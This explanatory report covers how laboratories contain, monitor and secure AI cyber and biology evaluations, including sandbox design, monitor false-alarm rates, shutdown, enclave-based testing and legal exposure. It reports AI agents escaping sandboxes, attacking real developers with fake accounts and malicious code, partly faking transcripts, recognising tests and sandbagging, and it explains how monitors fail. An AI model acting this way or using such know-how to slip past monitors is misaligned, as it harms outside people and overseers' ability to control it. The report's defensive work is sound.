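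That interface requires a key, which works like a password. Anthropic tells its partners to keep the key outside the test environment, where an agent searching the sandbox can't find it. ASD recommends that any other credentials expire quickly and that operators can revoke them at once. Under the American practices, an agent gets access only to what its task requires.

Some tests need a few outside connections. NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks all others, and a monitored gateway that all traffic must pass through. If the freight company test needs a standard programming package, the laboratory could permit a connection to one package store. The store would need as much scrutiny as the sandbox, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July through a store they were allowed to use. Copying the package into the sandbox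 beforehand would be safer.

The American agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure and limits on communication between agents. The laboratory would build new machines for each attempt and discard them afterwards, so one agent couldn't leave notes on them for the next. This would also keep the attempts statistically independent.

### Checking the seal and the task

Irregular's environments were connected to the internet while their users thought they were sealed. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to check the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to escape. People must supervise closely, and the model should stop and report if it succeeds. The exercise should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

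AISI has tried related methods. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests that safely measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, and in July its engineers described using leading models to look for configuration mistakes on AISI's own research platform. NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems. An isolated model of a water plant might meet that condition, but test equipment connected to a working plant would not.

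A model's failure to escape is limited evidence that the sandbox is secure. If it fails in all 1,000 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate still reaches about 0.4%. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce nearly 40 escapes. The rate should be lower in an ordinary test, where nobody has asked the model to break out, but the calculation shows why Anthropic wants partners to probe at length before they run thousands of simulations.

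Mistakes in sandboxes seem to be common. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found several configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a breach of systems outside the sandbox. Irregular notes that fictional names also need rechecking, because someone could register a website under the freight company's name after the laboratory first looked.

Next, the laboratory confirms that the task has a solution. Anthropic asks for a task that is solvable in principle. AISI is adding checks that models can solve it by the intended route, a stricter standard because a task might be solvable only through a shortcut that the laboratory would not want a model to take. A check before the run won't catch a target that fails later, as happened in January when Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable, so the laboratory should monitor the target as well as the agent.

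Checking whether a task can be solved is hardest on the most realistic tests. For example, nobody may know in advance whether a model can break into the real systems in Irregular's FrontierCyber. The laboratory could then tell the model that the task may be impossible and give it a simple way to stop. Anthropic doesn't include this in its list of what it asks of partners, although Opus 4.6 had needed a way to stop.

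### Writing the scope as an instruction

Anthropic wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. It also recommends phrasing those limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the connection is open, whereas the claim was false in Irregular's environments and gave models a reason to treat real websites as part of the simulation.

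A list of targets isn't enough if the model can reach anything else. AISI's July prompt included such a list but set no rules for using the internet. A prompt for the freight company test might let the model attack any machine in the range but forbid it to contact people or open accounts outside it.

ASD advises laboratories not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face supports this advice, because the agents had strict instructions and worked hard to get round them. A clear prompt can help if a model has misunderstood the limits of a test, but the laboratory still needs a sandbox and a monitor in case the model ignores those limits.

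### Monitoring an agent whose job is to attack

During the run, Anthropic wants a monitor to follow the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor can be a set of fixed rules or another AI model, but it must be given the scope of the exercise. If the agent goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. Anthropic's own monitor blocks suspicious actions before they happen. Previously, the company watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

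A permitted attack is hard to tell from a forbidden one. The model is allowed to scan the freight company's server for weaknesses, but the same scan of a real company's server would be an incident, and only the address would differ. Even the address isn't always enough to tell them apart, because an agent might have permission to download tools from a code-sharing site but not to post malicious code there. This is why existing monitoring tools, as Irregular found, flag so many permitted attacks.

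The rarity of real incidents makes this much worse. Irregular's rate was below 1 in 10,000, so take 10,000 runs with one real incident, and a monitor that catches the incident but also wrongly flags 1% of the other runs:

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

chance that a flag is real = 1 ÷ (1 + 100) ≈ 1%

The rarer incidents are, the more false alarms a monitor raises for each one. The six runs in Anthropic's first review were about 1 in 23,500 runs, so the same monitor would have raised about 235 false alarms for each one.

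A monitor like this would still save a lot of work. At ten minutes per transcript, checking 100 false alarms would take about 17 hours, or 1% of the time needed to read every transcript. But checking would be too slow for someone who has to stop a model before its next action.

Automatically ending every flagged run would distort the results. The monitor would wrongly stop about 1% of runs, probably including some of the most aggressive or inventive attacks. If those attacks were also the most likely to succeed, the test would understate the model's ability. Laboratories should therefore report how many runs their monitors ended.

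Even a 1% false-alarm rate per run is hard to achieve when runs are long. If a run has 300 turns and the monitor checks each one independently, it can wrongly flag only about 1 turn in 30,000 to meet that rate. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 turn in 1,000 would stop about 26% of harmless runs.

One solution is to check in stages. When the AI centre at NIST built a system to find cheating in transcripts, it started with "overzealous" automated reviewers that flagged, for example, any internet search. People then checked the results and refined the criteria. In the example of 10,000 runs, a second check that dismissed 95% of the false alarms would leave about five of them. If it also dismissed one real incident in ten, the laboratory would have to decide whether the time saved was worth the risk of missing real incidents.

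Sealing the sandbox makes the test safer and easier to monitor. If the freight company test allows no outside connections, any attempt to reach a real address breaks the rules, and a simple network alarm can catch it. With open internet access, the monitor has to judge what each connection is for.

Laboratories also have to protect the monitor. According to the National Law Review, the American practices recommend keeping logs out of agents' reach and assuming that the text a monitor reads might contain an attack on it. They also recommend canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent has left its permitted area.

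In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga points out that these practices cover monitoring of the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses. This matters because outside services keep their own records of account activity, which an agent would find harder to alter than its own transcript.

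Monitors that read a model's reasoning may be getting less reliable. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing by examining the available evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A laboratory that can also stop a run based on the model's actions or network traffic is less exposed to this decline.

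### Stopping, and starting again

ASD tells laboratories to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems when necessary. In the freight company test, staff could stage a harmless rule breach and measure how long it takes to disconnect the machines. AISI ended its July runs within about an hour of the alert. That was quick for an unplanned response, but the models in Booz Allen's imitation factory once got into the control zone in about a quarter of that time.

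NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend shutting down the affected agent automatically and pausing similar ones, which may be exploiting the same fault. Staff then revoke any credentials the agent reached. They also need to save the evidence before rebuilding anything. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt the package store in July, they wiped the agents' notes.

The agencies want time-stamped logs that nobody can alter undetected, and they want people, as well as models from a different family, to check the main findings. METR's investigation at OpenAI shows why both matter, because it had to rely on partly faked transcripts and on a model that had taken part in the attack.

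The American practices also cover near-misses, events that didn't become incidents but created a foreseeable or immediate risk of one. An example could be an agent trying to make a forbidden connection and being blocked. Near-misses should be more common than incidents, so they give a laboratory more chances to find a fault before anyone gets hurt.

Before restarting, the laboratory rebuilds its systems from verified copies and checks that the monitors, logs, allowlist and shutdown work. The agencies suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Someone then records the decision to restart and the remaining risk. AISI took about two months to complete the first phase of its changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and resumed most of its tests around 1 October.

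Earlier tests need review too. AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that every evaluation leave a "receipt" that records how the environment was set up. If a laboratory discovers a fault months later, it can tell its clients whether the fault affected their tests. Such a record would have been useful for the Opus 4.6 incident, which nobody noticed for about seven months.

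### Where the four sets of measures differ

The table compares the main points of each set.

| | Anthropic, August | AISI, October | NIST, NSA and CISA, October | ASD, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should follow it | Partners that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic itself | AISI | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Organisations that test AI for cyber work, especially their senior leaders |
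| Internet access | Off by default, with exceptions agreed for particular tests | Allowed only with a justification, under detailed network controls | Strict allowlist where possible, through a monitored gateway | Study how agents could misuse network access |
| Instructions and design | State the scope as instructions; confirm the task is solvable | Assume a model may exceed its remit; check the intended route works | State the scope and restrictions; assume agents will find weaknesses | Don't rely solely on prompts or model safeguards |
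| Monitoring and stopping | Live monitor alerts a person and ends the run | Live monitor can flag or block an action | Monitor several layers; stop the agent and pause similar ones | Rehearse emergency shutdown |

All four treat a model's good behaviour as an insufficient safeguard and say that somebody must be able to stop a test quickly. They differ mostly because their audiences differ. Anthropic's list is specific enough for an engineer to follow, while ASD writes mainly for the leaders who authorise tests. The American practices cover training as well as evaluation, and give the most detail on evidence and recovery.

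Anthropic specifies how partners should word restrictions in prompts, while ASD focuses on the danger of trusting prompts too much. A laboratory can follow both by writing a careful prompt and building the sandbox as though the model will ignore it.

None of the measures has a long record. The oldest, Anthropic's list, was barely three months old in early December. A laboratory would need about 30,000 runs without an incident to be 95% confident that its incident rate was below 1 in 10,000. Irregular says its rate was already below that. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to develop shared practices that could later inform formal standards. Experience from several laboratories would provide the evidence sooner.

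### Which tests need the internet?

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argued before the incidents that cutting off internet access can make a cyber test unrepresentative, because real attackers would have it. Irregular still makes this argument for some scenarios, and adds that a less realistic test may not reveal how criminals could misuse a model after release.

AISI used to accept this argument routinely for its cyber ranges, and judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It later acknowledged it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI now requires a justification for internet access, and says it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

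Irregular wants controlled internet access in some tests, and AISI has not banned such access, so their disagreement is about how often a test needs a live connection. That depends on what the attacker in the scenario would use the internet for, and many of those uses have an offline substitute.

| What an attacker uses the internet for | Possible offline substitute | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
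| Downloading tools and reading manuals | Copies stored inside the sandbox | Anything the laboratory didn't think to copy |
| Researching a target | Invented websites, staff profiles and documents | The contradictions and clutter of real information |
| Using email, code-sharing sites and cloud services | Imitation services inside the range | The security checks and sudden changes of real services |
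| Deceiving people | Consenting testers, or an AI model that plays them | The reactions of people who don't know it is a test |

The July test at AISI falls mostly in the first row, so a well-stocked local library might have served almost as well. A scenario about finding a company's forgotten systems on the public internet would lose more realism, because a laboratory can't copy the whole internet. The laboratory could perhaps split such a test in two, letting the model read real public information in one part and attack a sealed copy of the company's systems in the other.

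Offline tests can also reveal dangerous behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty training environments that rewarded cheating, then tested it in scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. Another AI model made up the result of every command, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real system. The tested model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

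OpenAI has decided against live internet access for training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes inside virtual machines, with further barriers that cut the whole group of computers off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to escape. OpenAI also says the Hugging Face attack showed that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. Training is easier to isolate than testing, because a company can leave a skill out of training more readily than a laboratory can leave it out of a threat model.

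Neither Irregular nor AISI seems to have published a comparison of the same models on the same range with and without the internet. A laboratory could run 40 attempts offline and ten with limited internet access under close human supervision. If the success rates differed widely, internet access would matter for that scenario. A small difference would be harder to interpret with so few attempts, but it would weaken the case for allowing internet access in thousands of attempts.

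Until someone produces that evidence, AISI's new rule is the better default. The benefit of live access is uncertain in many tests, and people who never agreed to take part bear much of the risk. For pre-release models, Anthropic adds a useful requirement that it and the evaluator first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. A realistic scenario would not by itself justify access if the monitor was too slow or raised too many false alarms.

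### Models that suspect a test

Another drawback of offline substitutes is that a model may notice they are fake. Even a real research platform gives clues. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

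AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model did not necessarily believe this, and the rate could differ in a hacking exercise. Still, its good behaviour in the alignment tests is less convincing, since it may have behaved well because it thought it was being watched.

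Anthropic and AISI already disagree about this in the AISI incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they examined, but they differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised a test. If recognition explains much of the improvement, the newer models might be less careful in real work than in the tests.

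Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. During the July incident, Mythos 5 wrote that GitHub, the code-sharing site it was using, was probably real, but it appears to have decided that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other AI developers.

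One recommendation is that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. This is sensible because the model could mistake a real system for a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because it doesn't show what the model would do if it thought the situation was real.

Capability evaluations are less vulnerable to this problem than alignment evaluations. The freight company test measures whether the model can steal the file, which it can show even if it knows the company is invented. The main danger is that the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, AISI compared ten methods of detecting it.

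A laboratory that measures hacking ability therefore has little reason to deceive the model about its environment. It can tell the model which machines belong to the exercise, that everything else may be real, and that it should stop if it can't tell the difference. A test of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching can't reveal that it is a test, so it needs a convincing imitation of the outside world.

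## What must a laboratory keep secret, and how?

Besides containing the model under test so that it can't reach outsiders, a laboratory has to prevent outsiders from getting access to the model and the other sensitive material it holds.

| What the laboratory holds | What could happen if it leaked |
|---|---|
| Access to reduced-safeguard models | Someone could use a model's full hacking or biological ability, with no filter to refuse |
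| Developers' confidential information | Rivals could copy training methods, and developers might tell testers less in future |
| Unpublished tasks and answers | Models could learn the answers in training, which would make later scores meaningless |
| Working exploits | Criminals could use them until someone repaired the software |
| Hazardous biological findings | An attacker could learn which approach works |

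Some of these losses are easier to undo than others. Staff can cancel a stolen key within minutes of noticing the theft, and a software company can fix a flaw. Replacing a leaked question set can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Nobody can take back a biological method once other people have copied it.

Access to a restricted model can leak through an outside company, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A small group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from details that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, as Fortune (2026) reported. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic found no evidence that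 the breach had affected its core systems. But the group still had access when the story came out about two weeks after the announcement.

Developers may react to this danger by giving testers less access, which makes the tests worse. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded study from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends matching security measures to the kind of access a test needs. A tester asking biology questions only has to send prompts and read the answers. Someone studying a model's internal activity needs much deeper access, and a thief could do more with it. Hurel and colleagues also recommend time limits on access and planning on the assumption that someone will eventually break in.

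### How attackers reached METR

METR has more to protect than most laboratories. For one study in 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR sorts its data and credentials into four levels.

| Level | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that METR has released | — |
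| Generic model access | Unpublished work on public models | Keys to public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results from private models, or reasoning that developers hide from users | Keys to private models, hidden reasoning or models without their normal safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training methods, release dates and developers' internal incidents | — |

METR tightly controls the two most sensitive levels and tries not to slow down researchers who work with the other two. Both of its 2026 security incidents began in the less protected part of this system.

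In March, a researcher with no sensitive access was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled the agents. A flaw silently turned off the app's login check, so anyone on the internet could use the app for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker got the key to METR's public-model account by asking an agent for it, then set up a way to get back into the server.

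Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, which the developer had given METR for free. That would have paid for about 7,000 attempts at "The Last Ones" with Claude Opus 4.6, at AISI's cost of $85 each. The key worked only on public models, so the attacker could not use it to access a model with reduced safeguards.

METR didn't notice because its own tests use huge numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors. Not every user of its usage dashboard could see the requests that the developer had blocked for exceeding limits. METR also received no large bill, because it had free credits, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

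The second incident was more targeted. In early May someone warned METR that hackers were trying to break into its systems, apparently for money and perhaps for access to leading models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords, scanned new services as METR launched them and sent staff deceptive messages. METR shut down nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated.

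During the same period, a bug in the search tool on METR's public transcript website could have let visitors search unpublished results in one of its databases. The database was supposed to contain only work on public models, but it also held some data from the sensitive level. METR took the search tool offline early in the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported it.

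METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or taken sensitive data, although the attackers had briefly probed the same search tool. METR thinks anyone looking for the sensitive transcripts would probably have triggered error messages. That is reasonable evidence, but METR had missed both the bug and the misplaced data until an outsider pointed out the problem. The four levels of protection also depend on staff assigning each file to the correct level.

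METR has since moved its public websites onto systems separate from its internal ones, so a mistake in one should no longer expose the other. Researchers need a security review before they put an app online, and METR has clarified its rules on using its credentials or data on personal machines. It has also added spending alerts where possible, made credentials expire sooner, shut down old systems and hired a head of security.

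### What AISI found on its own platform

UK AISI looked for similar weaknesses in its own research platform before an attacker could find them. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, which used a copy of the platform that held no real data. AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine, as someone might after stealing a password. The attacker's goal was to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

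The best attack combined five steps and gave an ordinary user access to other people's work without those people doing anything. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the attack but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The real platform had the same weaknesses, which AISI has fixed.

Asking a model to read the platform's source code was the easiest method to start but took the longest to complete. It produced the most warnings labelled "high" or "critical", but AISI's most experienced engineers had to check them, and many were harmless or less serious than labelled. Letting an agent attack the system, or having a security researcher direct a model step by step, produced more useful results. The tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000, excluding staff time.

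AISI's basic commercial alarm system did not flag anything the autonomous agents did. A more advanced system detected some of their aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to use credentials. An intruder with a researcher's stolen account could therefore have run a cheap attack that a laboratory with only basic monitoring would miss.

AISI also routes its researchers' requests to model suppliers through a layer of software, so that it can audit the requests and control costs. A similar system at METR might have revealed the stolen key sooner, but only if requests from the researcher's personal server had to go through it.

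### Testing without handing over the questions

A laboratory usually tests a private model by sending questions to the developer's computers. The developer can read the questions, and the laboratory has to trust it to keep them out of future training data. The developer could give the laboratory a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, but the weights are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026) know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a leading model's weights solely to protect a test.

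Their alternative is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that software cannot extract. Trask and colleagues describe a test in these steps:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave. It can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
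2. The chip produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software inside. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the laboratory sends in its encrypted questions.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. The test runs only after both approve it.
5. The enclave releases the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, then shuts down and destroys its memory key.

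The fourth step is difficult because the code may be secret too. If the laboratory can't read part of the developer's code, that part could copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide sections of code, as long as they use only approved basic operations that can't send data anywhere, such as addition.

An enclave could also reduce the damage from stolen credentials, because it runs only code that both sides have approved, whereas an ordinary key works until it expires or someone cancels it. The enclave doesn't protect results after they leave it, so a laboratory would still have to guard any dangerous answers.

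In 2024, UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for this purpose, tried the idea with the old public model GPT-2 and five biology questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the trial helped identify missing security features but had no real secrets to protect. A pilot announced in August 2026 used a private Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model on unused questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own set of questions.

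*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google could not see the evaluators' questions and that the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The technical report shows that the arrangement still depended partly on trusting Google. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect everything, because some of Google's code was proprietary and rewriting it would have taken too much work. Google's own service also checked the enclave's fingerprint.

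The method assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together to break the protection. In this pilot, Google owned both the cloud and the model, so the cloud provider was not neutral. AVERI's questions were still better protected than if AVERI had sent them to Google in readable form. An independent cloud provider and fully inspectable code would make the next test more convincing.

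Legal agreements and code review are bigger obstacles than computing speed. They take time, and testers often get only days before a release. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a slowdown of 1% to 3% on well-configured machines and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but Trask and colleagues also consider computing costs the smaller problem.

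Model size is another limit, because the pilot used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 such chips, all connected securely. Neither pilot ran an agent on a cyber range.

Developers and cloud companies, including OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon, are working on protected systems for everyday use. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the gap between demonstrations and working products "substantial". The American centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). No laboratory appears to routinely use enclaves to test models before release, so most still have to protect ordinary keys.

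### Why laboratories withhold tasks and results

Laboratories keep some tasks private because the tasks could help an attacker. A detailed question about a dangerous experiment can reveal which step matters, and its answer might explain how to do it. Even a harmless task can lose its value as a test if it ends up in training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions.

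If the questions or answers in a test for dangerous capabilities leaked, the results could overstate or understate the danger. A model that had memorised the answers would seem more capable than it was. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to refuse or fail them, which would make the model seem safer than it was.

SecureBio keeps some of its tasks to itself and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks it shares. A model that does much worse on the hidden tasks may have seen the shared ones before. The comparison works best for large leaks. If a model scored 70% on 200 shared questions, for example, its score on 50 hidden questions would have to be about 15 points lower for the difference to be statistically significant.

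SecureBio puts canary strings, unique pieces of text that are easy to search for, into its tests so that it can find public copies of them. It doesn't give developers the answers to its private tests, and it reports only overall scores so that they can't train a model to improve on particular tasks. When it removes hazardous details from a public report, it says whether the missing information affects its conclusions.

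The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides results into three groups. The public gets the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations. Trusted experts and government agencies can also see complete threat models and detailed methods. Private datasets and specific ways to exploit a model should go only to those who need to act on them. The forum suggests that evaluators could share these weaknesses more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period, such as 12 months.

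How much the public learns may also depend on the test result. The forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer says its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can check. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers might publish little more than the overall risk level. This is a reasonable way to prevent misuse, but it leaves outsiders with the least evidence about the most dangerous models. The developer also has a commercial interest in the decision, and the forum's guidelines come from discussions among its member companies.

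Secrecy also makes it harder for laboratories to learn from one another. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a group of biological evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. They can discuss only public information, and only in general terms, and may not exchange prompts, private questions or unpublished results.

Members can therefore see when two published tests used different settings, such as "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort, but they can't run each other's private tests to check whether the settings explain the different scores. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, says the group will recommend further studies where the published evidence is too weak to support a comparison.

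### What STREAM requires

A good report can make up for some of this secrecy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, written after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and nonprofits. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Examples of what a report must explain |
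|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Who might cause harm, how the test relates to that danger, and a sample question and answer |
| Test design and marking | How many questions there are, who wrote the marking rules and how closely graders agreed |
| Elicitation | Which model version the testers used, which safeguards were on and how they drew out its ability |
| Model performance | Scores, uncertainty and the number of runs |
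| Comparison | How people performed, or why a human comparison wasn't suitable |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind and how long it had to study the results |

A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer decides before a test that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence of the ability and would lead to more testing. Stating this in advance makes it harder to explain away a worrying result.

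STREAM allows developers to hide sensitive details in two ways. They can black out parts of a sample question, such as the pathogen and the steps of the method, while leaving enough to show what kind of answer it requires and how hard it is. They can also leave details out of the report without losing points if they give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers still can't check those details, so the statement's reliability depends on the body that makes it.

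The standard also doesn't measure the quality of the test, so a developer could get full marks by clearly describing a badly designed one. The standard doesn't fully cover uplift trials or expert red-teaming either, although McCaslin and colleagues offer some early advice on reporting trials.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM standard to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. None included a sample question, full details of elicitation or a description of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether it tested simple facts or complex planning. Publishing a single question with the dangerous parts removed would have helped, with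 little risk of spoiling the test.

The details of how a test was run can also change what its results show. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. On the harder standard version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement in a potentially dangerous ability that the easier version did not show.

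Elicitation is harder to report because the details can help attackers and may be commercially valuable. The Frontier Model Forum found that many experts wanted to publish them, but too few for it to recommend this. STREAM's independent check seems a sensible compromise, because a specialist could confirm that the developer had tried hard enough without publishing the technique.

### Withheld data and classified knowledge

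Government testers can hold the test questions themselves. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a programme that tests volunteers' models on unseen data. NIST keeps the data in a closed environment so that it can't end up in training sets. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises common data and scoring, which should make results easier to compare. However, the first three tasks involve analysing images, so the programme does not yet test dangerous abilities.

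Testing AI for nuclear weapons risk needs more secrecy because the knowledge needed to judge an answer may be classified. An expert without access to the secrets might not recognise a dangerous answer, and even the questions could reveal which details matter. The UK government argued when it introduced its institute that only governments could run national security tests of this kind.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The American centre's newer agreements also allow classified testing, and NIST says developers often give the centre models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

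The NNSA and Anthropic later built a filter to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. The agency couldn't share its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. According to Anthropic, they used sample prompts from the NNSA to create hundreds of artificial test cases. This let them test the filter without sharing either, but artificial prompts may not match what real users would ask.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that the filter is pointless if Claude never learned any nuclear secrets. This is a fair objection to using the filter as proof of safety. But a model might work out something sensitive from public information, and only people who know the secrets can tell whether it has.

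When a test is classified, the public can't see the questions, check the marking or judge how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's ability. A government could still publish the number of attempts, the time allowed and which safeguards were switched off, unless those details were sensitive too. Scientists with security clearance who had not worked on the test could check the rest.

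## Who authorises the tests, pays for them and answers for harm?

A computer's owner can authorise attacks on it, so a laboratory can legally test a model on a cyber range it owns. The laboratory can't authorise attacks on anyone else's computers, even if its contract with the developer allows them. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 both prohibit unauthorised access to computers. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a victim from suing.

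The same laws protect power stations and water plants. Britain also has a more serious offence for unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or the economy. A court can impose a life sentence if the act puts lives at risk.

Laws on dangerous pathogens mostly control physical material. In the United States, anyone who keeps a pathogen or toxin on the federal "select agents" list must normally register with the government, and staff with access need an FBI security check. British organisations must notify the Home Office before they keep a listed pathogen, and the police can demand the names of people with access. The harmless organisms in Active Site's trial are not on the American list. The American rules also cover DNA that could produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but not a DNA sequence stored on a computer. A laboratory can therefore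 keep a model's detailed answers about a listed virus without registering.

A model's written answers can still cause legal trouble. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to record, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Academic research counts as an excuse, and safety testing probably would too, but no court appears to have ruled on transcripts from an AI test.

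Secrecy law is strictest for nuclear weapons. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about weapon design is restricted from the moment someone creates it until the government declassifies it. It is unclear how this applies to a model that works out a sensitive detail from public facts. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from unclassified sources. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the higher courts never settled the question. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly binds officials and government contractors, while other laws restrict disclosures about nuclear sites and uranium enrichment.

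### When nobody told the model to attack

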